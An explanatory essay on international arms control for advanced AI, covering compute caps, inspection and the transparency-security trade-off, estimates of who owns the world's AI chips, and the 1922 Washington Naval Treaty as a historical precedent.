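# International arms control for AI and the obstacles to giving up computing power

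## What an AI arms control agreement would limit

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit the numbers, development or use of a technology with military importance. Governments have made such agreements about battleships, nuclear missiles and poison gas. Researchers have now drafted proposals for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence. Some are meant to slow a military race, and others to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. These proposals would mostly limit compute, meaning both the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it.

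### Why compute

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a particularly good place for governments to intervene. A published algorithm is easy to copy, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. Chips are physical objects, so two users cannot have the same hour of a chip's time, and whoever holds the chip can keep everyone else from using it by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. They can usually find them too, because a large cluster needs a large building and a lot of electricity. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than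 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. As of early 2024, a single company manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

Work on AI arms control often measures computing in FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, which allows a single number to describe a building full of different AI chips. According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten thousand times larger, would take the same 16 chips nearly two centuries or 16,000 chips ten weeks, so it would require deliberate planning and a large facility.

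Most of the growth in training compute has come from buying more hardware. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from about 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, and spending on that scale leaves evidence.

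Still, compute is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The draft treaty states a preference for limiting training by what the finished system can do, but settles for FLOP. The proxy becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows increasingly capable systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that substantial danger will probably come from later stages: post-training, which modifies a model after its main training, and inference, which is running the model. Whether compute tracks military danger is even less certain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that the link is tighter for military systems than for AI in general, but leaves the testing to future research. Finding a data center doesn't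 reveal what it is computing, and much of the difficulty of AI arms control arises because someone must either look inside or trust the owner's report.

### Four different demands

People who call for limits on compute may be asking for a cap on training runs, inspection of chips that stay with their owners, a pool of chips in a joint laboratory, or the destruction of computing capacity. Owners would give up much more under some of these than under others, so an owner's agreement to one is little evidence that it would accept another.

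Under a cap, states agree that nobody in their territory will train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Owners keep all their chips and can still rent them out, train smaller models and run existing ones for customers. Running models already took up most AI compute in 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, lose the most because they give up their next model and the lead their expensive hardware would have given them. The hyperscalers (the largest data-center operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would probably also lose some of the demand that justifies building new data centers.

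Under inspection, the chips stay in their owner's country, in a monitored facility where inspectors check how the owner uses them. This is a form of verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep an agreement. An owner who accepts inspection loses secrecy about customers, how a developer designs its training, and perhaps the data. The 2025 draft treaty would let inspectors see the training data of monitored runs, so it needs restrictions to protect the trade secrets, health records and classified material that they might find there. How far technical methods of checking chips can reduce this exposure is a separate question.

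Pooling means transferring compute, or the right to use it, to an institution that several states govern jointly. Two laboratories can both use a shared algorithm, but an owner who gives an hour of chip time to a joint laboratory can no longer use or sell that hour. If the laboratory shares its results among all members, the owner has also contributed to a rival's progress. Proposals for such a laboratory differ widely in how much compute members would hand over.

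An owner that destroys computing capacity loses it permanently, and nobody else gains the use of it. The advantage of destruction is a long breakout time, the time a party needs to build the forbidden thing once it decides to break an agreement. Under a cap alone, a state keeps all its hardware and could begin a prohibited run the day it changed its mind. A state that had scrapped its chips would first have to make or buy new ones, and the supply chain has very few suppliers.

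Sastry and colleagues likewise list an international chip registry, physical limits on networking chips together, multi-party control of risky training runs, and a joint AI "megaproject" as separate options. They add that their own group disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable. In practice, some measures depend on others. Without inspections, a cap on computing power would rely on trust or espionage. A joint laboratory does little to restrain a race if its members keep larger clusters at home, so most versions of pooling would also need a cap.

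### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states that would both gain from restraint rarely agree to it because inspectors would see more than whether a state is arming. They illustrate the resulting waste with military spending in 2016, when the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, or about 2.2 percent of everything it produced. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains less than it appears to, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side look, and with enough inspection neither side needs to trust the other.

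Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period a secret attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*; if it fails, the watching state notices it with probability *τ*. The arming state keeps to a deal when

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the surplus from the deal, or what the two sides together save by not arming or fighting. *W* − *V* is the advantage of a newly armed state over one that suffers the punishment for cheating, and *δ* discounts the next period relative to the present one. The left side of the inequality is what a state stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it stands to gain. The inequality holds when *τ* is high enough, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

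Satellites and spies sometimes reveal enough to meet the transparency requirement. If they don't, the suspected state has to allow inspections. These raise transparency (*τ*), but they also teach the inspecting state things that would help it in a war or an arms race. If the inspecting state would learn so much that exploiting the knowledge beats keeping the deal, the other side will refuse to let it in. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. The two requirements conflict in what is called the transparency–security trade-off, because inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect. The results carry over, and a severe trade-off on either side is enough to rule out any deal.

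In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however fast a cheat could arm and however decisive the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. A common fear about AI is that one party will make a sudden leap, but this result shifts attention from the speed of the leap to what inspection would reveal besides compliance.

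### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two requirements meet. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states. A state that cheats and escapes detection gets 30. A state that inspectors catch gets 0, and without an agreement both get 0. If inspection catches cheating with probability *p*, a cheat can expect 30(1 − *p*), so compliance pays when

10 ≥ 30(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

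Suppose inspection that good exposes secrets worth 8 to each side, whether that side complies or cheats. Because the loss is the same either way, the two-thirds threshold does not change, and each honest state keeps 10 − 8 = 2. That is better than 0, so a deal is possible. If the secrets are worth 12, each state ends up at −2 and stays out, even though both would still like mutual restraint and would still gain nothing by cheating.

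Gentler inspection would not save the agreement. At *p* = 1/2, cheating brings 15 on average against 10 for honesty, so both sides would cheat, however few secrets inspection exposed. Other changes would help. If a state's own satellites caught cheating seven times in ten, it would not need to send inspectors. If the agreement came with trade concessions worth 5 to each party, which a cheat would also enjoy unless the inspectors caught it, honesty would bring 15 and cheating an average of 35(1 − *p*). The detection threshold would then drop to about 57 percent, and even a loss of 12 from inspection would leave each side with 3. But if undetected cheating were worth 100 in the original example, as it might be for a technology that settles a war, detection would have to reach 90 percent, and inspection that thorough would presumably expose more secrets.

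The example treats exposed secrets as a loss, while Coe and Vaynman treat them as a temptation for the other side, but the deal fails in much the same way. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar condition for a pause in frontier AI: cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains. If compute keeps growing during the pause, however, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster with each month, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures are illustrative and don't predict real dates. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a cap on training would last only a limited time if chip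 production were left uncapped.

### How rare, and on what evidence

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the United States and the Soviet Union. In the starkest case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the security service that had concealed the programs. He lived in the palaces, and the same service guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman count the resulting failure of inspection among the causes of the 2003 war.

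Open societies have had the same worry. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, were the exception. According to a 1951 CIA estimate, more thorough inspection would let the Soviet Union hide less but would also make the United States disclose more.

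Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" but give no count of agreements. They say most date from the later twentieth century, and conjecture that spy satellites and electronic eavesdropping explain why. Their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how much arming took place where the trade-off sometimes arose, not how many failures the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for variety and do not claim they are a random sample. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on American beliefs about nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks have a case only because the inspection that would satisfy them is too dangerous to accept, and that a government seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest cost. Their reply is persuasive, but it assumes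 that governments reason about arms roughly as they do in the model.

An impartial third-party inspector might avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether each side is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep secrets, and that trust would be hard to win after the weapons inspections in Iraq.

### When military and civilian use look alike

AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. So does nearly everything else that armed forces buy, so the label alone predicts little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) break dual use into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look harder when the uses are difficult to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is widely used.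 Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into 29 cases because some technologies changed character over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, among them long-range missiles after 1970. Dual use put few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, among them warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with intelligence or narrowly drawn inspections as the check. |
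| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, among them the production of nuclear material. Some agreements, including nuclear ones with intrusive inspection. | 5 cases, among them drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and it has many uses. Satellites moved into this zone during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could not work out how to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections could disclose too much about both military and civilian space systems. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, the last in 1987–89, ended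 without agreement.

A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but similar limits succeeded in the early 1970s. The two papers emphasize different reasons. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads, so the two no longer looked alike. Both changes may have mattered. This difference in emphasis matters in practice for AI because governments can pay for better sensors, but a clear outward difference between military and civilian AI may never appear.

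Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges" because the features that mark a system as military are hidden in its code, and states will be reluctant to show code that might reveal much else. They prefer rules about behavior to rules about possession, though they accept that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

This verdict is about AI systems and does not directly apply to chips. The data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, although Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of what they left out would have landed in the dead zone. A cap on training runs also avoids half of the problem, because any run above the limit breaks the rule and inspectors do not have to determine whether its purpose is military. Coe and Vaynman write in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized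 vehicles, including civilian ones, and might then have controlled mechanized armies without inspectors. They would have lost the civilian value of cars and trucks. A compute cap would likewise sacrifice civilian value to make cheating easier to see, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much the economy would have gained from the forbidden models.

Integration remains a problem. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or its other industries, which Vaynman and Volpe think is why states let them in. A single data center, however, may store a bank's records and run a drug company's research and a defense ministry's software. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, and the comparison is fair for counting and tracking but much weaker for inspections inside a facility.

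A past treaty or a present proposal can look generous and still be impossible to keep. A party's incentive to comply depends on what it could gain by secretly keeping what it agreed to give up, how likely it is to be caught, and what it receives for complying. Each case, from battleships to chips, therefore raises three questions: what did each side give up, who could check that it had done so, and what did it get in return?

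## Who owns the world's AI computing power

No public register of AI chips exists, and the largest owners publish few numbers. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that infers who owns the chips from manufacturers' revenue, company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite images. It estimates that a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, while governments and universities own very little.

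### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the AI compute it tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The tracked total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's supply. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

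The next largest owners are much smaller. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000. (SpaceX has since bought xAI, and Epoch now calls the combined AI business SpaceXAI.) These two and the five hyperscalers, all American, had about 78 percent of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent through official purchases, about as much as Oracle. Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest, which belongs largely to smaller cloud companies.

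Older citations of this data give the hyperscalers a lower share. Epoch AI explains in its list of corrections that until April 2026 it did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

### How Epoch estimates ownership

Most of the world's AI compute runs on Nvidia chips, so estimating who owns it mostly means working out who bought Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI first uses Nvidia's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it has sold. Nvidia has told investors that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, and financial analysts have published estimates of how that half divides among them. Epoch reconciles the two sets of figures, then checks the results for Meta and Microsoft against what each company spent on buildings and equipment.

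Revenue shares slightly understate how many chips the largest customers own, because those customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they receive

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, this adds 3 to 6 percent to their chip counts.

Epoch could estimate CoreWeave's computing power from its electrical capacity. During 2024 the company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip including servers and networking. In 2025 CoreWeave reported its megawatts but not its chips, so Epoch estimated the number of chips using the power per chip, adjusted for newer models. The resulting 90 percent interval, 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents, is narrow compared with the interval for Google's TPUs, 3.1 million to 4.5 million.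 An inspector who could meter a site's electricity could check its owner's declarations in a similar way, but only if the inspector also knew which chips were inside.

These numbers have other limits. An H100-equivalent compares chips only by their peak speed at 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic that AI systems often use. It leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. Epoch counts a chip as sold when the manufacturer records the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

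Ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without using strict legal criteria. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, for example, and will own part of Hyperion, a site Meta is building. A government that wanted to transfer such a site to an international body would have to deal with those investors as well as the AI company.

### Owners and users

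Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google and, since 2026, also from CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that mostly belong to their parent companies, which need many of the same chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what each developer was using in December 2025:

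| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power. DeepMind's is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search. The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Because a competitor's estimate is weak evidence, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a larger error in the Anthropic figure. The same document checks the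 OpenAI figure against the $16.3 billion that the company reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. At market prices, that would rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on electricity.

OpenAI is also the only one of the five to have published its total power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew roughly 17-fold in those two years, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. This was faster than the growth in its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research, including training, and running its models for users.

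The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the world's running compute if installation takes one quarter. The rest runs systems that choose advertisements and posts, models from smaller developers, and scientific and commercial work. An agreement about the most advanced AI would not have to restrict most of the world's chips. But it would have to make sure that nobody switched those chips to a forbidden training run, so inspectors might have to watch many owners who have no interest in building superintelligence.

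The developers' share may not stay this low. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the stock, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and the chip industry may not be able to supply such growth.

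Because owners and users are often different companies, an agreement may need the cooperation of both. A cap mainly restricts the developer, which may own no chips, while inspection and pooling affect both the cloud company and the developer renting from it. To match OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, a joint laboratory would have needed about 9 percent of all the AI computing power sold by then, or more than a third of Google's total.

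### New spending and the largest sites

The owners are adding compute very quickly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies spent 84 percent as much in that quarter as in all of 2024. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total of $720–740 billion is slightly lower than their July forecast, because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after delays in getting capacity from other companies.

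PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Both totals include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's retail warehouses, and none of the companies discloses how much it spends on AI chips.

Much of this money goes into a few very large sites. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By March 2026, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached about 690,000. Meta's Prometheus passed it in May with about 760,000. In June, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, and by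 November Epoch was calling it the world's largest AI data center.

Planned data centers are even larger. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, nearly a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. That date is uncertain because construction often runs late. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. A new site could therefore be built and start running while a treaty is still being negotiated.

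Large sites are fairly easy to find, as supporters of compute limits point out. In September 2026, a database of AI data centers kept by the research institute Epoch covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Governments have better satellites and can demand records from companies in their territory, but the amount of compute missing from Epoch's database suggests that a complete list would still need the owners' help.

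### Governments and universities

Governments once owned many of the world's most powerful computers. Their machines remain important for science and weapons research, but private companies now own much more AI computing power.

The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons. In November 2025 it led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers with a score of about 1.8 exaflops, or 1.8 billion billion operations per second. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD chips, each of which performs roughly as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. By that measure, it has less than 1 percent of the computing power of Google's fleet.

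TOP500 scores cannot be converted directly into H100-equivalents. The ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations using 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more precise than the 8-bit arithmetic used to calculate H100-equivalents. Dividing El Capitan's TOP500 score by the 8-bit speed of an H100 would give about 900 chips, roughly one-fiftieth of the better estimate. Submission is also voluntary, and most large commercial AI clusters are missing from the list. Chinese operators have largely stopped submitting their fastest machines.

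In October 2025 the department announced a larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The government would depend on one of the hyperscalers, Oracle, to help build it with Nvidia at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, less than half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

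Other national programs also rely on companies. Nvidia attributed 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own AI capacity. Governments usually promote these projects, but Epoch AI notes that corporations own them. In the United Arab Emirates, the technology company G42 owns Stargate UAE, which OpenAI is to use. In June, Epoch forecast that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. The European Union already owns several supercomputers jointly with its member states and is planning larger AI sites.

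China's state holdings are harder to measure. Provincial and city governments have financed computing centers, and telecom companies or local firms run some of them. Epoch groups all mainland buyers together and warns that this does not mean the Chinese government owns the chips. No reliable public figure separates the state's compute from that of companies such as Alibaba. The distinction may matter less in China than elsewhere, because the government has strong powers over private companies.

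Universities have far less computing power than the largest AI companies. Princeton announced in 2024 that it was buying 300 H100s for academic research. OpenAI ended that year with about 386,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 1,300 times as many. Many American researchers apply for computing time through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation opened as a pilot in January 2024. It gives them access to federal supercomputers and to computing that companies have donated. Universities can therefore contribute researchers to a joint laboratory but hardly any compute.

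| Owner, user or site | Date | Approximate H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | End of 2025 | 14 million | Chips sold to them |
| Google | End of 2025 | 5 million | Chips sold to it or made for it |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1.7 million | Rented compute, from power capacity |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 | One private site |
| Stargate UAE | December 2026 | 250,000 | Forecast for one site |
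| Solstice, US government | Announced 2025 | 250,000 | Planned number of chips |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | January 2026 | 130,000 | One private site |
| El Capitan, US government | November 2025 | 44,000 | Number of chips; TOP500 score of 1.8 exaflops |
| Princeton purchase | 2024 | 300 | Number of H100s |

The dates and methods differ, so the table is useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. But the differences are large enough to conclude that governments cannot equip a competitive international laboratory by combining the machines they already own. They would have to buy chips, rent them, or take them from companies by law. El Capitan would also be especially awkward to contribute, because foreign inspectors might learn about American nuclear weapons from the software it runs.

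### The split by country

American companies run data centers on several continents, so ownership doesn't show where chips are. To locate them, Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71 percent by coincidence, since the hyperscalers' figure measures ownership rather than location.

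Estimates of China's share range from 5 percent to about 12 percent, partly because they count different things. The lowest figure covers only the chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels. It leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

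Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite US export controls, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of the country's total. Much of the evidence comes from criminal indictments and journalism, which cover only discovered cases. In trade records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof.

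The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its comparison as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to get. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, but this ranking is based on the chips' rated speed, which they may not reach in practice.

Even allowing for these errors, the United States has far more computing power than China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. But the errors are large enough to matter for an arms control agreement. The high and low estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, roughly 80 times the 16,000 chips that could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in ten weeks.

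### Whose consent an agreement needs

About 82 percent of the compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and China. An agreement between their governments would cover most of the world's chips, and no limit on compute could do much without the United States. However, the US government owns only a small fraction of the compute in the country. It can regulate companies in its territory, so a cap does not strictly require the hyperscalers' consent. Their consent matters more for inspection, because their engineers know the systems. It matters most for pooling, because the government would have to pay the companies or override their property rights to give an international laboratory a large share of their hardware.

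China is more important than its share of the world's AI computing power suggests. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of its total, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. That is more than OpenAI was using, although the Chinese chips belong to many owners and often run less efficiently. A national project that combined these chips would be large enough to worry the United States, and American officials would have little reason to accept a cap that left China out.

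Other countries become more important as companies build data centers abroad. One in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents early in 2026, more than any Chinese site in Epoch's list. If a Chinese company rents chips from an American company in a third country, a rule based on territory makes the host country responsible, a rule based on ownership makes the American company responsible, and a rule based on use makes the Chinese company responsible. Negotiators would have to choose one of these rules or let all three governments claim jurisdiction over the same machines.

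The inspectors' list would also go out of date quickly. The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate, a perfect inventory would cover only 38 percent of the world's compute a year later. If inspectors took three months to compile it, it would already be missing about a fifth when they finished.

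The same growth makes it easier to begin by registering new chips. If every manufacturer registered each chip it sold from a certain day, the register would cover about 62 percent of the world's compute after one year and 85 percent after two, even if nobody found any older chips. This would require the cooperation of a few chip designers and manufacturers, including Huawei, instead of every data center owner. The older chips would be a shrinking share of the total but could still amount to millions of H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to find enough of them to prevent a state from building a secret cluster with the rest.

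## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap battleships they already owned and others still under construction. They did so without inspectors, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. The treaty is a counterexample to the claim that states never give up costly military capacity.

### The race after 1918

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time. The United States had begun a program to build 16 of them in 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson continued it after the First World War. Japan's navy planned 16 of its own in response. Britain still had the strongest fleet, and its admirals wanted new ships to stay ahead.

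All three countries were also in an economic slump. John Maurer of the US Naval War College reports in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Japan's naval budget rose from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending. In 1921, Japan's economy shrank by more than 8 percent and Britain's by 9.7 percent. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for Japan's program, admitted that Japan could not keep up this pace of spending. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, hated the idea of American naval supremacy but feared a race against the richest country in the world, which could also demand harsh terms for Britain's war debts.

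The United States could best afford to continue, but Congress was unwilling. Senator William Borah introduced a resolution asking the president to call a conference on cutting naval spending, and Congress passed it by a large majority. President Warren Harding, who had campaigned for a big navy, gave in. He also saw that if the other countries rejected his offer, he could more easily persuade Congress to pay for the ships.

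### Hughes names the ships

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan when the delegates expected a welcoming speech. He offered to scrap 227,740 tons of older battleships and 15 capital ships that the United States was still building, although it had spent more than $330 million on the new ships and some were over 60 percent complete. In return, Britain would give up four new ships and 19 older ones, and Japan would give up seven new ships, ten older ones and eight that it had only planned. The plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), listed many of the ships by name. The Tampa Times put the total for the three navies at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons.

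Hughes argued that the powers had to stop building altogether, because each country's building program would provoke another and rules for continuing the competition would fail. He also insisted that no country should make the sacrifice alone. To divide the sacrifice, he needed a common measure of naval strength, and he chose the tonnage of capital ships, including those under construction.

Japan's naval staff wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. Under the final ceilings, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Katō accepted 60 percent on condition that the United States and Britain stop fortifying their bases in the western Pacific. Without stronger bases in Guam and the Philippines, an American fleet would have trouble fighting near Japan. Hughes expected Congress to refuse the money for those bases anyway,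 so he gave up little. Maurer concludes that the agreement left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables during these talks. Their chief, Herbert Yardley, ran a secret bureau in New York disguised as a company that compiled commercial codes. Over a few months, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to the U.S. Army. Historians disagree about how much this helped. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the results mixed, because some translations arrived after the newspapers had the story, but credits them with helping the Americans push Japan to its minimum position. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) gives the cables less weight, because Hughes hardly departed from his original plan. They probably made it easier for him to hold out for 60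 percent. They were much less useful for checking compliance, since knowing the terms Japan would accept didn't show what its shipyards would do later.

### The terms

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. France and Italy, which Hughes had left out of his opening figures, each accepted a third of the American tonnage. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these limits:

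| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

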